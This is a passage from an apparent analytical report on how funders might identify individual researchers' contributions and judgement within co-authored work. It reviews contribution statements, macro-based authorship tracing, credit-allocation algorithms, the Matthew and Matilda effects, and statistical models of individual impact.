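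The lead category is too broad to measure taste, because an author who only supervised or only wrote would count as a lead. *Not Just Large* (2026), which uses the same definition to study East Asian research teams, acknowledges the stricter alternative of counting only those who conceived and designed the experiments. Xu and colleagues report an L-ratio of 0.43 for *PLOS ONE*. This is lower than the figures that Larivière and Zhao each found for conceiving and designing alone in largely overlapping sets of papers, even though the broader definition should produce more leaders. The three teams must have processed the statements differently, and if a funder used such scores to compare individuals, the results would depend on those choices.

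Xu and colleagues found that the same researcher, on teams of the same size, tended to produce more novel work when more of the team had lead roles. This gives reason to doubt that originality is a fixed personal trait, though they note that the cause remains unclear.

### Tracing who wrote which section

Another approach is to examine what authors typed. Researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science usually write papers in LaTeX, a typesetting system that lets them define shortcuts, called macros, for symbols and phrases they use often. They tend to reuse their macros across papers. In *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, Yang, Pei and Wu (2025) used these habits to identify individual writers in 1.6 million source files posted on arXiv between 1991 and 2023.

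Yang and colleagues first recorded which macros each author had used in earlier papers. When one of those macros appeared in a joint paper, they attributed it to that author, or split the credit if several co-authors had used it before. They estimated each author's share of the writing by dividing the macros attributed to that author by the total. In a 2012 paper by Huber and Lindner, for example, they attributed 8 macros to Huber and 40 to Lindner, which gives shares of one sixth and five sixths. They estimated shares this way for 583,817 scientists on 730,914 papers.

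They checked the results against 1,276 self-reported contributions. Of the people the method identified as writers, 88% had reported writing, and the method identified 69% of all those who had reported it. A more direct test used editing records from Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor, but covered only two papers, with 14 author records in total. The correlation was moderate (0.50) and could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

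First authors' macros were more concentrated in technical sections, such as methods and results, while last authors' macros were more concentrated in the introduction and discussion, which Yang and colleagues call conceptual. The measure compares how each person's own writing divides between sections, so this pattern doesn't establish that senior authors supply the judgement. Suppose a first author has 40 macros in a paper, 10 of them in the introduction, while the last author has 8 macros, 4 of them in the introduction. The last author appears more focused on the introduction, at 50% against 25%, even though the first author contributed more than twice as many macros to it.

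The method also measures only writing. A senior author may write a persuasive introduction to a project that someone else chose, and that person may write nothing. Castro's argument against the first probe would leave no macros, because the team never wrote up that work. The method may also miss young researchers' writing, because they have few earlier papers from which to collect macros. Co-authors pick up macros from each other, which may make it harder to tell who wrote what.

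### Narrower roles since ChatGPT

Contribution statements would become more useful to funders if fewer people took part in forming each idea. Bianchini and Coroama found a small change in this direction in *PLOS ONE* papers from 2018 to 2025, mostly in newly formed teams. The average number of authors per paper credited with ideation, which their study defines as conceptualization or methodology, fell from 4.07 in 2018 and 2019 to 3.77 in 2024 and 2025. After they adjusted for team size, field and other characteristics, the share of a team with such a credit was 2.6 percentage points lower in 2025 than in 2022. For papers with ten authors, that is about one fewer credited author for every four papers. Authors also took on slightly fewer kinds of task, and their tasks overlapped less with their colleagues'.

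As a rough calculation, suppose one of the authors credited with ideation made the decision that mattered, and a funder has no other clue. With 4.07 candidates, each has about a 25% chance of being the right person. With 3.77, the chance is about 27%, so the funder gains little. A funder who knew only that the average paper in 2018 and 2019 had 6.6 authors would have had a 15% chance of picking the right person. The contribution statement therefore helps more than any change since ChatGPT.

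Narrower roles can even mislead. If the invented team had divided its work more strictly, Adeyemi might have received credit only for investigation, even though the paper's main insight began with Adeyemi's observation. Credits for people also leave out whatever a language model supplied, so Bianchini and Coroama propose that authors rate AI involvement in each CRediT role from 0 to 5. They rate AI involvement in their own paper's conceptualization at 2, meaning that AI supported specific parts of the activity.

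It is uncertain whether AI caused the changes. ChatGPT became available to almost every team at once, so Bianchini and Coroama had no comparable group without it. Instead, they extended the trend from 2018 to 2021 and tested whether later papers departed from it. Any other change in research or reporting habits after 2022 could produce the same pattern. The pandemic could be one cause, but the share of authors credited with ideation still falls by 2.2 points when only 2018–2019 and 2024–2025 are compared. Many papers published in 2023 must also have been started before ChatGPT existed.

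The contrast between new and established teams is informative but imperfect. Bianchini and Coroama count a team as new unless exactly the same set of authors has published together before, so adding one newcomer makes a team new, and almost nine in ten teams are. Established teams are also smaller. Only 213 teams published in the journal both before and after the change, too few to follow the same people over time. The data also don't include who used AI. CRediT roles in *PLOS ONE* are all-or-nothing, so a colleague who went from shaping the whole idea to making one suggestion could still have the same credit.

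### The Transformer footnote

Authors can be much more specific when they describe their contributions in their own words. The best-known example is *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Ashish Vaswani, Noam Shazeer and six colleagues, which introduced the Transformer, the design behind most large language models. Earlier language systems mostly used recurrence, which processes a sentence one word after another, while the Transformer uses self-attention, which relates each word directly to the others. In a footnote on the first page, the eight authors state that they contributed equally and are listed in random order, then describe what each person did.

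| What a funder might ask | Answer in the footnote |
|---|---|
| Who proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention? | Jakob Uszkoreit, who also started the effort to test the idea |
| Who designed and built the first Transformer models? | Ashish Vaswani, with Illia Polosukhin |
| Who proposed scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the method of representing word positions? | Noam Shazeer |
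| Who experimented with other versions of the model? | Niki Parmar and Llion Jones |
| Who built the software that replaced the team's first code? | Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez |
| Who decided which versions to keep? | None |
| Who chose translation as the main test? | None |
| Which proposals failed, and who made them? | None |

The contribution note in "Attention Is All You Need" is far better evidence than a shared credit for conceptualization. A funder learns from it that Uszkoreit proposed the direction and that Shazeer contributed three particular ideas to the design. The note also gives more information than its claim of equal contribution, since it describes Vaswani as "crucially involved in every aspect of this work" and Shazeer as the other person involved in nearly every detail.

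The paper's experiments give some indication of how much individual ideas mattered. Shazeer proposed multi-head attention, which runs several attention calculations in parallel. With only one, the model scored 0.9 points lower on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, than with the best number. He also proposed the fixed representation of word positions, but replacing it with one that the model learned made almost no difference. These tests measure what a component adds to the finished design, so they can't show whether Uszkoreit's proposal would have succeeded without Shazeer's ideas, or whether someone else on the team would soon have thought of those ideas.

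The largest gap in the contribution footnote to "Attention Is All You Need" is that it doesn't show who chose between options. According to the footnote, Parmar tried "countless model variants", and somebody had to decide which of them deserved more time. That may have been Parmar, Vaswani, Shazeer or the whole group. The footnote also covers only one successful project, so a funder cannot tell from it how often any of the eight authors had backed a bad idea.

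### Mistaken, generous and missing credits

Authors may not remember their own part consistently. Ioannidis cites earlier research in which authors described their contributions to the same paper twice and the two accounts agreed only modestly. This also weakens the studies that treat contribution statements as the truth, because when the macro method or the neural network disagrees with a self-report, the self-report may be wrong.

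Contribution statements also come out of negotiation between colleagues who will need each other again. A senior author loses little by sharing credit for conceptualization with a student, and a student may find it hard to object when the senior author claims it. When both names are listed under that role, a funder cannot tell whether the two contributed equally or one was included as a courtesy.

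Larivière and colleagues cite analyses of medical journals that found guest authors, who had not contributed substantially, on 18–19% of sampled articles. Ioannidis points out that this practice can spread if evaluators count a paper in full for each author, because two researchers can then both improve their records by adding each other's names. Department heads may collect many such papers, and their records would then suggest good judgement about projects they barely knew.

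The same analyses found that 8–11% of articles had ghost authors, people who had contributed substantially but were not listed. Other contributors are missing because authorship rules exclude them. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires every author to have contributed substantially to the design or the data, helped to draft or revise the paper, approved the final version, and accepted responsibility for the work. Someone who suggests the decisive experiment in conversation but never works on the draft does not qualify, nor does a research director who only chose which project got the computing power.

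## Whom do outsiders credit for a team's work?

Few people with an opinion about a researcher have read the contribution statements on that researcher's papers. Most connect results with the names they know in the field. A funder who asks experts to suggest strong candidates is collecting these associations.

### The Matthew effect

Famous scientists tend to receive more credit than lesser-known ones for similar work. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect in 1968, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have plenty. His paper, *The Matthew Effect in Science*, relied mainly on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. A chemist told Zuckerman that people remembered the laureate's name on a paper and forgot the others. Another laureate said that readers took the co-authors for technicians if the laureate's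 name came first, and credited the laureate anyway if it came last. Some laureates therefore left their names off joint papers. Merton found these accounts credible because the laureates were describing an unfairness that benefited them.

The history of the Matthew effect is an example. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, published twenty years after the original paper, Merton repeated his earlier admission that the original had drawn so heavily on Zuckerman's interviews that it should have carried both their names.

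A fair test of the Matthew effect needs two people who contributed equally but differ in fame. The geneticist Richard Lewontin and the biochemist John Hubby came close to providing one. In 1966 they published a pair of papers, one on a method and one on its results, and described both as completely joint work. Hubby's name came first on the methods paper and Lewontin's on the results paper. Other scientists later cited the results paper about 525 times and the methods paper about 310 times. Lewontin and Hubby attributed the difference to the Matthew effect, because Lewontin was much better known to the population geneticists who read the papers. But those readers may have cared more about the results than the method.

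Reputation can mislead a funder because opinions that look independent may have the same origin. Suppose ten experts recommend Ekman, who led the team in the invented paper on detecting false answers. If each assumes that Ekman was responsible for the same three joint papers, their ten recommendations contain little more information than one. The experts will probably credit Ekman with the team's next success too, and Ekman's reputation will grow without any new evidence about whose judgement led to that success.

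Junior co-authors have the opposite problem. One of the laureates said that when a candidate has published only with a famous scientist, employers wonder how much of the work was the candidate's own and how the candidate will do outside that laboratory. Merton found that good independent work can later resolve both doubts, and that people then give the junior author more credit for the earlier joint papers. But independent work requires money and a position, and reputation affects who gets them.

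### Calculating credit from citations

*Collective credit allocation in science* (Shen and Barabási, 2014) presents an algorithm that estimates what share of the credit for a joint paper the scientific community gives each author. The estimate is based on what scientists cite alongside the paper. The assumption is that if they often cite it with one author's other work, they probably see it as part of that author's research.

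The calculation starts with all the later papers that cite the joint paper. The next step is to list everything those papers cite, and to weight each item by the number of papers that cite it together with the joint paper. The joint paper is on the list too, with a weight equal to its own number of citations. The authors of each listed paper then split its weight equally, whatever their order. The score of author *i* is therefore

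*c*ᵢ = the sum, over every listed paper *j*, of *A*ᵢⱼ × *s*ⱼ,

where *s*ⱼ is the weight of paper *j*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 divided by its number of authors if *i* is one of them, and 0 otherwise. An author's credit share is that author's score divided by the total for all authors of the joint paper.

Suppose ten later papers cite the invented paper. Six also cite an older paper that Ekman wrote alone, and four cite a paper by Dufour and an outside colleague.

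| Author | From the joint paper (weight 10, five authors) | From Ekman's solo paper (weight 6) | From Dufour's other paper (weight 4, two authors) | Score | Credit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adeyemi | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11% |
| Brandt | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11% |
| Castro | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11% |
| Dufour | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 22% |
| Ekman | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 44% |

Ekman gets four times as much credit as Castro, although the calculation uses no information about what either of them did on the project. Now suppose Dufour writes a solo paper, and ten new papers cite both it and the joint paper but neither of the older papers. Dufour's share of the credit for the joint paper rises to 42%, and Ekman's falls to 26%. Merton's laureates described this delayed recognition.

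Shen and Barabási tested the algorithm on 63 Nobel-winning papers with more than one author, in physics, chemistry and medicine. In 51 of them (81%), the laureates had the largest credit shares, wherever their names appeared in the author list. Albert Fert, who shared the 2007 physics prize, was the third of nine authors on a winning paper and got 24% of the credit, more than twice as much as any co-author.

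In one of the misses, an astronomer named Filippenko got the largest share of the credit for both papers behind the 2011 Nobel Prize in Physics because he had co-authored both, although he was not the intellectual leader of either. In another, Arthur Ashkin got 40% of the credit for a 1985 paper on cooling atoms with lasers, and the laureate Steven Chu only 24%, because Ashkin had already published influential work in the area. Ashkin's share was even larger at first and fell partly because he stopped publishing.

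Agreement with the Nobel committee doesn't show that Shen and Barabási's algorithm measures contribution, since the committee hears the same opinions as everyone else in the field. Antony Hewish won a Nobel prize in 1974 for the discovery of pulsars, and many scientists felt that his co-author Jocelyn Bell should have shared it. The algorithm gives Hewish 25% of the credit and Bell 19%, slightly less than the paper's third author. Shen and Barabási conclude only that the committee's choice matched the community's perception. They warn that their method does not capture anyone's precise role, that it disadvantages young scientists, and that letters from co-authors could give an entirely different picture.

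People who leave research can lose almost all credit for their work. Douglas Prasher was the first to clone the gene for a glowing protein that biologists now use to see inside cells. He mailed the gene to two researchers who later shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work with the protein. Wang and Barabási recount in *The Science of Science* (2021) that Prasher was driving a courtesy van for a car dealership when he heard about the prize.

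### Recognition in larger teams

Teams have grown much faster than the number of their members who win prizes. *Large Teams Overshadow Individual Recognition* (Yang, Ginther and Wu, 2025) examined 683 papers that 432 Nobel laureates mentioned in their award speeches between 1905 and 2016. The average number of authors per paper rose from 1.5 to 4.5, while the average number of laureates stayed at about 1.1. The share of authors without the prize therefore rose from 27% to 76%. Since at most three people can share a Nobel prize, larger teams were bound to have more authors without one, and the rise doesn't mean that the wrong people won.

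Yang and colleagues also compared credit with work on 181,289 joint papers, using Shen and Barabási's credit shares and estimates of who wrote each paper based on authors' LaTeX macros. In two-author teams, first authors did 0.2% more of the measured work than last authors and received 8% less credit. In six-author teams, they did 42% more and received 13% less. Career age, the number of years since an author's first publication, was a better predictor of who would get the most credit for a paper than being its main contributor.

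These results are less striking than they sound. The macros capture only writing, and the credit scores rise with the number of relevant papers an author has published, so the measure itself favours older authors. Career age could therefore predict credit even if scientists gave no extra credit for seniority. The wider gap in larger teams may have a similar cause, because each author gets a smaller share of the joint paper's weight, which makes their other papers count for relatively more. The safest conclusion is that scientists tend to cite a joint paper alongside other work by its established authors, whoever did the writing.

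### Credit for women

Gender also affects whom outsiders credit. In *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science*, Rossiter (1993) collected cases of women scientists who lost credit for their work and named the pattern the Matilda effect, after the American suffragist Matilda J. Gage.

Economics provides unusually good evidence because alphabetical author lists leave outsiders to guess who did what. In *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work*, Sarsons, Gërxhani and colleagues (2020) followed 613 economists who came up for tenure, a permanent position, at leading US universities. They adjusted for the quality of the economists' papers, citations and other characteristics. Each additional co-authored paper was associated with an increase of 7.4 percentage points in a man's chance of tenure, but only 4.7 points in a woman's. When all the co-authors were men, the increases were 7.8 points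 for a man and 1.8 for a woman. Women who wrote all their papers alone had tenure rates similar to men's.

Career records can't rule out that women contributed less to papers they wrote with men, so Sarsons and colleagues ran an experiment. Participants saw the combined quiz score of two people and predicted how each would do on later quizzes. When the topic was associated with men, participants predicted lower scores for women. A second experiment, with human resources staff, found that differences in credit came largely from beliefs about how well men and women perform. Quizzes are very different from research, but these experiments show that people divide credit unequally even when they see only a joint result.

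The paper's own author list also shows little about how the work was done. Sarsons had submitted the paper alone, and a journal had conditionally accepted it, when three researchers with a closely related experiment got in touch. Two of them had discussed such an experiment with Sarsons in 2016. All four agreed to merge their projects, and a note on the first page explains who designed which experiment. A reader who saw only the four names would probably assume they had worked together from the start.

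Women are also more likely than men to be left off the author list. *Women are credited less in science than men* (Ross, Glennon and colleagues, 2022) used university payroll records to identify everyone who worked in 9,778 research teams, including people who never became authors. After adjusting for job title, team and days worked, it found that women were 13% less likely than men to appear on any given article from their team, and 58% less likely to appear on a patent. Payroll records don't show who contributed to which article, so some of the missing people may have had no claim to authorship. But in a survey of 2,660 scientists by Ross and colleagues, 43% of women and 38% of men said that others had excluded them from authorship. A funder who sees only the author list can't correct for such exclusions.

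### How expected credit shapes co-authorship

Scientists know roughly how outsiders will divide the credit, and this influences whom they work with. In *Credit History*, Gans and Murray (2013) retell a story about a medical fellowship that asked applicants what percentage of each joint study was theirs. When every member of one team applied, their answers added up to 300%.

In Gans and Murray's model, a scientist can complete two steps of a project alone, collaborate on both, or publish the first and leave the second to somebody else. Collaboration becomes too common if co-authors' credit shares add up to more than 100%. Suppose two scientists could each write a paper worth 10 units alone, or write two papers together worth 9 each. They produce more by working apart (20 units against 18). If outsiders split the credit for joint papers equally, each scientist would earn 9 by collaborating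 and 10 alone, so they would work apart. If outsiders gave each author 80% of the credit for each paper, each would earn 14.4 by collaborating, so they would collaborate. Male economists may face this incentive, since Sarsons and colleagues found that they gained nearly as much from a co-authored paper as from a solo one.

The Matthew effect can instead prevent good collaborations. Suppose the two joint papers would be worth 15 each, but outsiders would give 80% of the credit to a famous author and 20% to an unknown one. The unknown author would get 6 in credit by collaborating and 10 by working alone, and might well refuse to collaborate. Gans and Murray point out that the famous scientist would then work alone too, and nobody would observe the Matthew effect because there would be no joint papers to show it.

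Junior researchers often publish with a famous scientist even though outsiders may give that scientist the credit, because a famous name attracts readers. One of Merton's laureates worried that nobody would read a student's paper if he left his name off it. A funder should therefore be careful about drawing conclusions from a candidate's list of co-authors. Someone who has never published with a famous scientist may have had no offers, or may have decided to protect the credit for their own ideas.

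### AlphaFold and the Nobel Prize

In 2024 John Jumper and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) lists 34 authors, with Jumper first and Hassabis last, and the other 32 did not share the prize.

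An outsider who knew only what author order usually means would have picked the same two people. This match is some evidence for the committee's choice, since the team presumably agreed on the order. But author order doesn't show who decided to work on proteins, who proposed the design that succeeded, or who persuaded the others to abandon designs that failed.

In 2023, Jumper and Hassabis won the Lasker Award, a major prize in medical research, for AlphaFold. In *Starting at Go*, an article about the award, Rothman (2023) first credits the achievement to Hassabis, Jumper "and their coworkers", but in the next sentence credits only Jumper and Hassabis with adding the machine-learning methods that made the difference. Rothman probably intended no slight, and most people shorten a list of 34 names in the same way.

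Later papers do little to distinguish the team's members. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) lists 48 authors, 19 of whom had also worked on the 2021 paper, and Jumper's name has moved from first to last. If these two papers were the only evidence, Shen and Barabási's algorithm would give all 19 people the same share of the credit for the earlier one. It could single out Jumper and Hassabis only from their other publications. A funder looking for the judgement behind AlphaFold would find two famous people who have little need of a grant, and 17 colleagues it couldn't tell apart using the prize or these two author lists.

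### Do senior authors get credit for their taste?

Outsiders may be right to credit senior authors. In many laboratories the head chooses the problems and younger researchers run the experiments, so a last author who wrote almost nothing may still have made the most important decision. A person-based funder hopes to pay for such decisions. Merton reports that almost all the laureates believed a sense of taste in choosing important problems mattered most in their work. Larivière and colleagues found that senior researchers do more of the conceptual tasks, which fits this view.

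Crediting the famous author can also make statistical sense. Someone who has succeeded with many different partners will probably succeed again. If a team needs only one good member to succeed, the famous author's record already explains a shared success, so that success is weak evidence about an unknown co-author. The Matthew effect could therefore be unfair to junior researchers and still help funders predict who will do good work.

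But this works only if the famous author's reputation rests on something other than papers whose credit is equally uncertain. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane once let his student S. K. Roy try an experiment on rice that Haldane considered rather badly planned. Roy's experiments turned out to be important, and Haldane thought Roy deserved about 95% of the credit. Roy had no doctorate, and Merton quotes Haldane's prediction of what others would therefore conclude: "So either the research is no good, or I did it." A funder who credited Haldane would have rewarded the person who had misjudged the experiment.

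Junior members of famous laboratories may also have better taste than their reputations suggest. The laureates typically said they had learned to recognise important problems while training with outstanding scientists, and 34 of 55 American laureates had worked under earlier prizewinners when they were young. Famous laboratories may teach taste or just attract people who already have it. Either would give funders a reason to take their junior members seriously.

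Records made before anyone knew the results could show whether senior authors' extra credit reflects taste or fame. If dated proposals and messages showed that senior authors usually suggested the problems that succeeded, and turned down others that failed elsewhere, the credit would reflect taste. If junior authors usually suggested the problems and senior authors merely approved them, it would reflect fame. The records would have to include failed projects, because someone who oversees thirty projects will have a few successes even with ordinary judgement. The Polymath projects, in which mathematicians tackle a problem together online, come close to providing such records. Gans and Murray note that participants make every conjecture and failed approach public, so an outsider can see who suggested what.

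Asking the team afterwards is much less reliable. Wang and Barabási describe a study of manuscripts submitted to the *Croatian Medical Journal* in which 69% of 919 corresponding authors disagreed with their co-authors about who contributed what.

Another test of fame's effect would be whether winning a prize changes a scientist's share of the credit for old papers, since it can't change what they contributed. Shen and Barabási compared laureates' credit shares in the three years before and after their prizes, and found that most rose. This looks like the Matthew effect, but other scientists may also have learned from the prize who had led the work. A better test would compare winners with finalists whom the judges had rated almost equally. If the winners' share of the credit for old joint papers rose much more than the finalists', the likely cause would be fame.

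## Can statistics separate a researcher from the team?

Most researchers work with several sets of co-authors during their careers, so a statistician can set aside who got the credit and compare how teams do with and without a particular person. This comparison gives an individual effect, an estimate of what that person adds to output. From a reliable estimate, a funder could learn something about Castro or Dufour that their place in an author list doesn't show.

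### Changing one member at a time

Statisticians in basketball and ice hockey rate players by plus-minus, which measures how a team's score changes while a player is in the game. If a coach replaces one player and keeps the rest, the change in the team's results estimates the difference between the two players. *Teams* (Bonhomme, 2021) extends this idea to economists and inventors.

Suppose papers by A and B are worth 12 units on average, and papers by A and C are worth 9. B seems to add 3 units more than C, but this doesn't show how good either of them is. B and C could add 7 and 4, or 10 and 7. If B and C also write together and average 11, the only solution is 5 for A, 7 for B and 4 for C. A paper by A alone would also have been enough to work out all three values.

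In Bonhomme's simplest model, a team of *n* people produces

λₙ × (α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ) + ε,

where each α is one person's contribution, λₙ adjusts for the size of the team, and ε covers everything else that affects the result, including luck. Bonhomme illustrates the method with five people who form five teams. The outputs below are invented, and they ignore luck and the adjustment for team size.

| Team | Output | What follows |
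|---|---|---|
| Person 3 alone | 4 | Person 3 adds 4 |
| Person 5 alone | 6 | Person 5 adds 6 |
| Persons 3 and 4 | 9 | Person 4 adds 9 − 4 = 5 |
| Persons 2, 4 and 5 | 13 | Person 2 adds 13 − 5 − 6 = 2 |
| Persons 1 and 2 | 10 | Person 1 adds 10 − 2 = 8 |

Person 1 ranks best of the five, but that conclusion depends on results from all the others. If Person 3 really adds 4 but got lucky and produced 6 alone, the same calculation would give 6 for Person 3, 3 for Person 4, 4 for Person 2 and 6 for Person 1. One lucky paper would distort the estimates for four people, three of whom did not work on it.

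Without the team of Persons 2, 4 and 5, we would still know that Persons 1 and 2 add 10 between them, but not whether that is 8 and 2 or 2 and 8. Statisticians call this an identification problem. A hundred more papers by the pair would let us measure their total very precisely but still not show how to divide it. If Adeyemi and Dufour joined and left every project together, nobody could separate their contributions by looking at output alone, even if they had many other colleagues.

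This problem hardly affected the economists Bonhomme studied. Bonhomme had to drop only 30 of the 6,509 who had each published at least five articles between 1995 and 1999. But about three quarters of their articles had a single author, which gave the calculation many starting points. An AI lab where nobody publishes alone would need many overlapping small teams instead.

### Can a strong author make up for a weak one?

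Adding up contributions assumes that a person's contribution doesn't depend on their colleagues. In *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention*, Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) dropped this assumption and examined 24 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Jones is the economist who attributed the growth of teams to the burden of knowledge.

They give each person an index *a*, which is the citation impact their model expects from that person's solo work. For a team of *n*, the expected impact is

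βₙ × [ (*a*₁^ρ + *a*₂^ρ + … + *a*ₙ^ρ) / *n* ]^(1/ρ).

The part in square brackets, with its exponent, is a generalised mean, one of a family of averages that includes the ordinary mean. The parameter ρ determines whether this average is closer to the team's weaker or stronger members, and βₙ is the advantage of working in a team of n people. The table shows the effect of different values of ρ for two authors with indices of 2 and 10, if β₂ is 2.05.

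| ρ | Whose index matters most | Average of 2 and 10 | Expected impact of the joint paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity | Only the weaker author's | 2 | 4.1 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | Mainly the weaker author's | 3.33 | 6.8 |
| 1 (ordinary average) | Both equally | 6 | 12.3 |
| Plus infinity | Only the stronger author's | 10 | 20.5 |

Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated a median ρ of −1.49 for papers and −0.95 for patents, and a median two-person advantage of 2.05 for papers and 1.44 for patents. Two equally strong scientists therefore get about twice as many citations for a joint paper as either would get for a solo one. But with ρ at −1, authors with indices of 2 and 10 can expect only 6.8 together, less than the stronger author would get alone. The stronger author gets more citations per paper by collaborating only if the partner's index is at least about a third of their own.

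Joint results are therefore most informative about the weaker author. If the author with an index of 10 were twice as good, the expected impact of the joint paper would rise by only 9%, from 6.8 to 7.5, but it would rise by 71%, to 11.7, if the author with an index of 2 were twice as good. A funder trying to tell a good researcher from an outstanding one will learn little from papers written with much weaker co-authors, and should look at solo papers or papers written with equals.

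If a famous scientist's index is already well established, the success of a paper written with an unknown student is mainly evidence about the student. Readers usually do the reverse and credit the famous name, according to Merton's laureates. As in the weakest-link case, one partner's known ability raises the estimate for the other.

The low values of ρ have another possible explanation. Senior scientists may keep their best ideas for strong colleagues and give beginners safer, duller projects. Papers with beginners would then get fewer citations because of the project, but the formula would attribute the difference to the beginner.

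Ahmadpoor and Jones found that their index predicted the impact of papers and patents that were not used to estimate it better than existing measures did. It was also better at identifying which scholars had been elected to the US National Academy of Sciences. The first result is more useful to a funder, but it is a weaker test of attribution than it sounds, because if A and B publish together again, a model can forecast their next paper well from their combined strength even if it has divided that strength wrongly between them. Predicting the impact of work that people do with entirely new partners would be a harder test.

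### How much of the variation comes from people?

An average person effect could be real and still explain little about any one paper. Bonhomme measured how much it explains, using the quality of the journal as the measure of each article's output. For a paper with two authors, the model splits the variation in output as follows:

variance of output = λ₂² × [Var(α₁) + Var(α₂)] + 2λ₂² × Cov(α₁, α₂) + Var(ε).

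The differences between teams can be split into three parts. The first comes from differences between individual researchers. The second comes from sorting, since teams differ more from each other when strong researchers work together. The third comes from everything else.

Differences between individuals explained 33% of the variation among solo articles, 19% among articles with two authors and 14% among those with three. Sorting explained 17% for two authors and 20% for three. Other factors accounted for more than half of the variation in every case, and about two thirds for solo articles. Even in a field where people often worked alone, knowing exactly how good the authors were would leave most of the variation among articles unexplained.

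A rough calculation from Bonhomme's estimates suggests that a funder learns much less about an economist from co-authored articles than from solo ones. Suppose the funder averages the results of five solo articles for each of many economists. About 72% of the variation between those averages would reflect lasting differences between the economists, and the rest would be chance. With five three-author articles each, the figure would be about 30%, even if the funder already knew how good all the co-authors were. The funder would need around 30 three-author articles to learn as much about an economist as from five solo ones.

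Estimates of individual ability also exaggerate the differences between people, because some had good luck and others bad. Before Bonhomme corrected for this, the estimated role of individual differences was about a third too high for solo articles and about 90% too high for articles with three authors. The same errors hide sorting. In the five-person example, Person 3's lucky paper made Person 3 look too good and Person 4 too bad, because their joint output was fixed. Estimates for co-authors therefore tend to err in opposite directions, which makes strong people appear to work with weak ones. For inventors, the estimated contribution of sorting was slightly negative before the correction and clearly positive after it.

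The correction applies to the population as a whole, so it gives a better estimate of how much economists differ, but a funder can't use it to identify which of them were lucky. The bias is worst when the data include people with only one or two articles, who are often the ones a funder most hopes to discover.

Bonhomme then allowed for complementarity by sorting economists into four types and estimating the average output of every combination. Economists of the top type averaged 14.9 working alone and 23.3 working with each other. With any lower type they averaged between 4.1 and 11.3, less than they did alone. This agrees with Ahmadpoor and Jones, who used a different model and measure of success.

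The two lowest types wrote almost equally weak solo articles, at 0.6 and 0.8, but with a top author the lowest type averaged 11.3 and the second-lowest averaged 4.1. Some people may contribute much more to a team than their solo articles suggest, so relying on solo work is risky. However, collaborations between the lowest types and top authors may be too rare to measure well, since there were almost none between the highest and lowest types in another version of the model.

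Results were similar for inventors of computer and communications technology. Individual differences explained 38% of the variation in citations to solo patents, 32% for patents with two inventors and 19% for those with three. Bonhomme also estimated inventors' types from patents granted between 1995 and 1999 and used them to examine teams between 2000 and 2005. The types that had looked better in the first period still did better in the second, though by a smaller margin, which is evidence that the estimates have predictive value. But when Bonhomme added a model of how inventors choose partners and how much they patent, the share due to individual differences in two-inventor teams fell from 30% to 9%. A funder can be fairly confident that some inventors are better than others, but much less confident about the size of the difference.

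### The Q parameter

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, summarise a whole career in one number. They write the citations that a paper receives in its first ten years as

*c* = *Q* × *p*,

where *p* is the paper's potential, which they treat as luck, and *Q* belongs to the scientist and stays the same throughout a career. To estimate *Q*, they average the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts and subtract the average logarithm of *p*, which is 0.92. A physicist with many papers that typically get 20 citations would have a *Q* of about 8. One famous paper changes the estimate very little. In a record of 20 papers, ten times as many citations for one of them would raise *Q* by only 12%.

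The main sample was 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. A scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between, so a recent hit doesn't mean someone is improving. *Q* was quite stable. For 95% of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, it differed between the first and second halves of their careers by no more than chance would produce. *Q* also identified Nobel laureates better than total citations did.

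But luck was much more important for any single paper. The variance of the logarithm of *p* was 0.93, against 0.21 for *Q*, so *Q* accounts for only about 18% of the variation between papers. Forecasts based on *Q* were useful but understated the uncertainty. Sinatra and colleagues used physicists' first 20 papers to predict their h-index, the largest number *h* for which a scientist has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. The later h-index was within two standard deviations of the prediction for 71% of the physicists, compared with the roughly 95% expected if the model had estimated the uncertainty correctly.

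The model is a poor guide to research taste. It assumes that every scientist draws projects from the same range of potential and differs only in how much they make of them. A scientist who always chose problems twice as promising as other people's would get twice the *Q*, and so would one who chose ordinary problems but did the work twice as well. A funder could use *Q* to find people whose papers do well, but not to tell whether good choices are the reason.

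*Q* also doesn't separate anyone from the team, because the basic calculation counts a joint paper's citations in full for each author. Sinatra and colleagues tried dividing the credit between authors, and the model still fitted. They also found that leaving out any one collaborator made little difference to a scientist's *Q*, which is good evidence that *Q* doesn't depend on a single partner. But someone who has spent a career in an excellent laboratory, with ten strong colleagues at any time, would pass the same test.

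Sinatra told Northeastern University, in *New study*, that *Q* measures "how the scientific community perceives an individual's output", not the scientist's quality. Institution, location and gender may all affect *Q*. Simkin (2020) goes further in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, arguing that any ability behind a high *Q* is more likely to be a talent for marketing.

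Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, questions whether the model needs talent at all. Misprints that spread from one reference list to another suggest that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. Papers that already have many citations then attract more, so copying and chance can explain why some papers do so much better than others. Explaining why the same person has several successes also requires that one success help the next, perhaps because readers look for more work by an author they know.

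Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, tried to separate lasting differences between people from this kind of momentum. They studied programmers who publish software packages and measured a project's impact by how many other packages came to depend on it. If one success temporarily helps the next, projects close together in a career should have more similar impact than projects far apart. Any similarity that remains between distant projects must come from something lasting.

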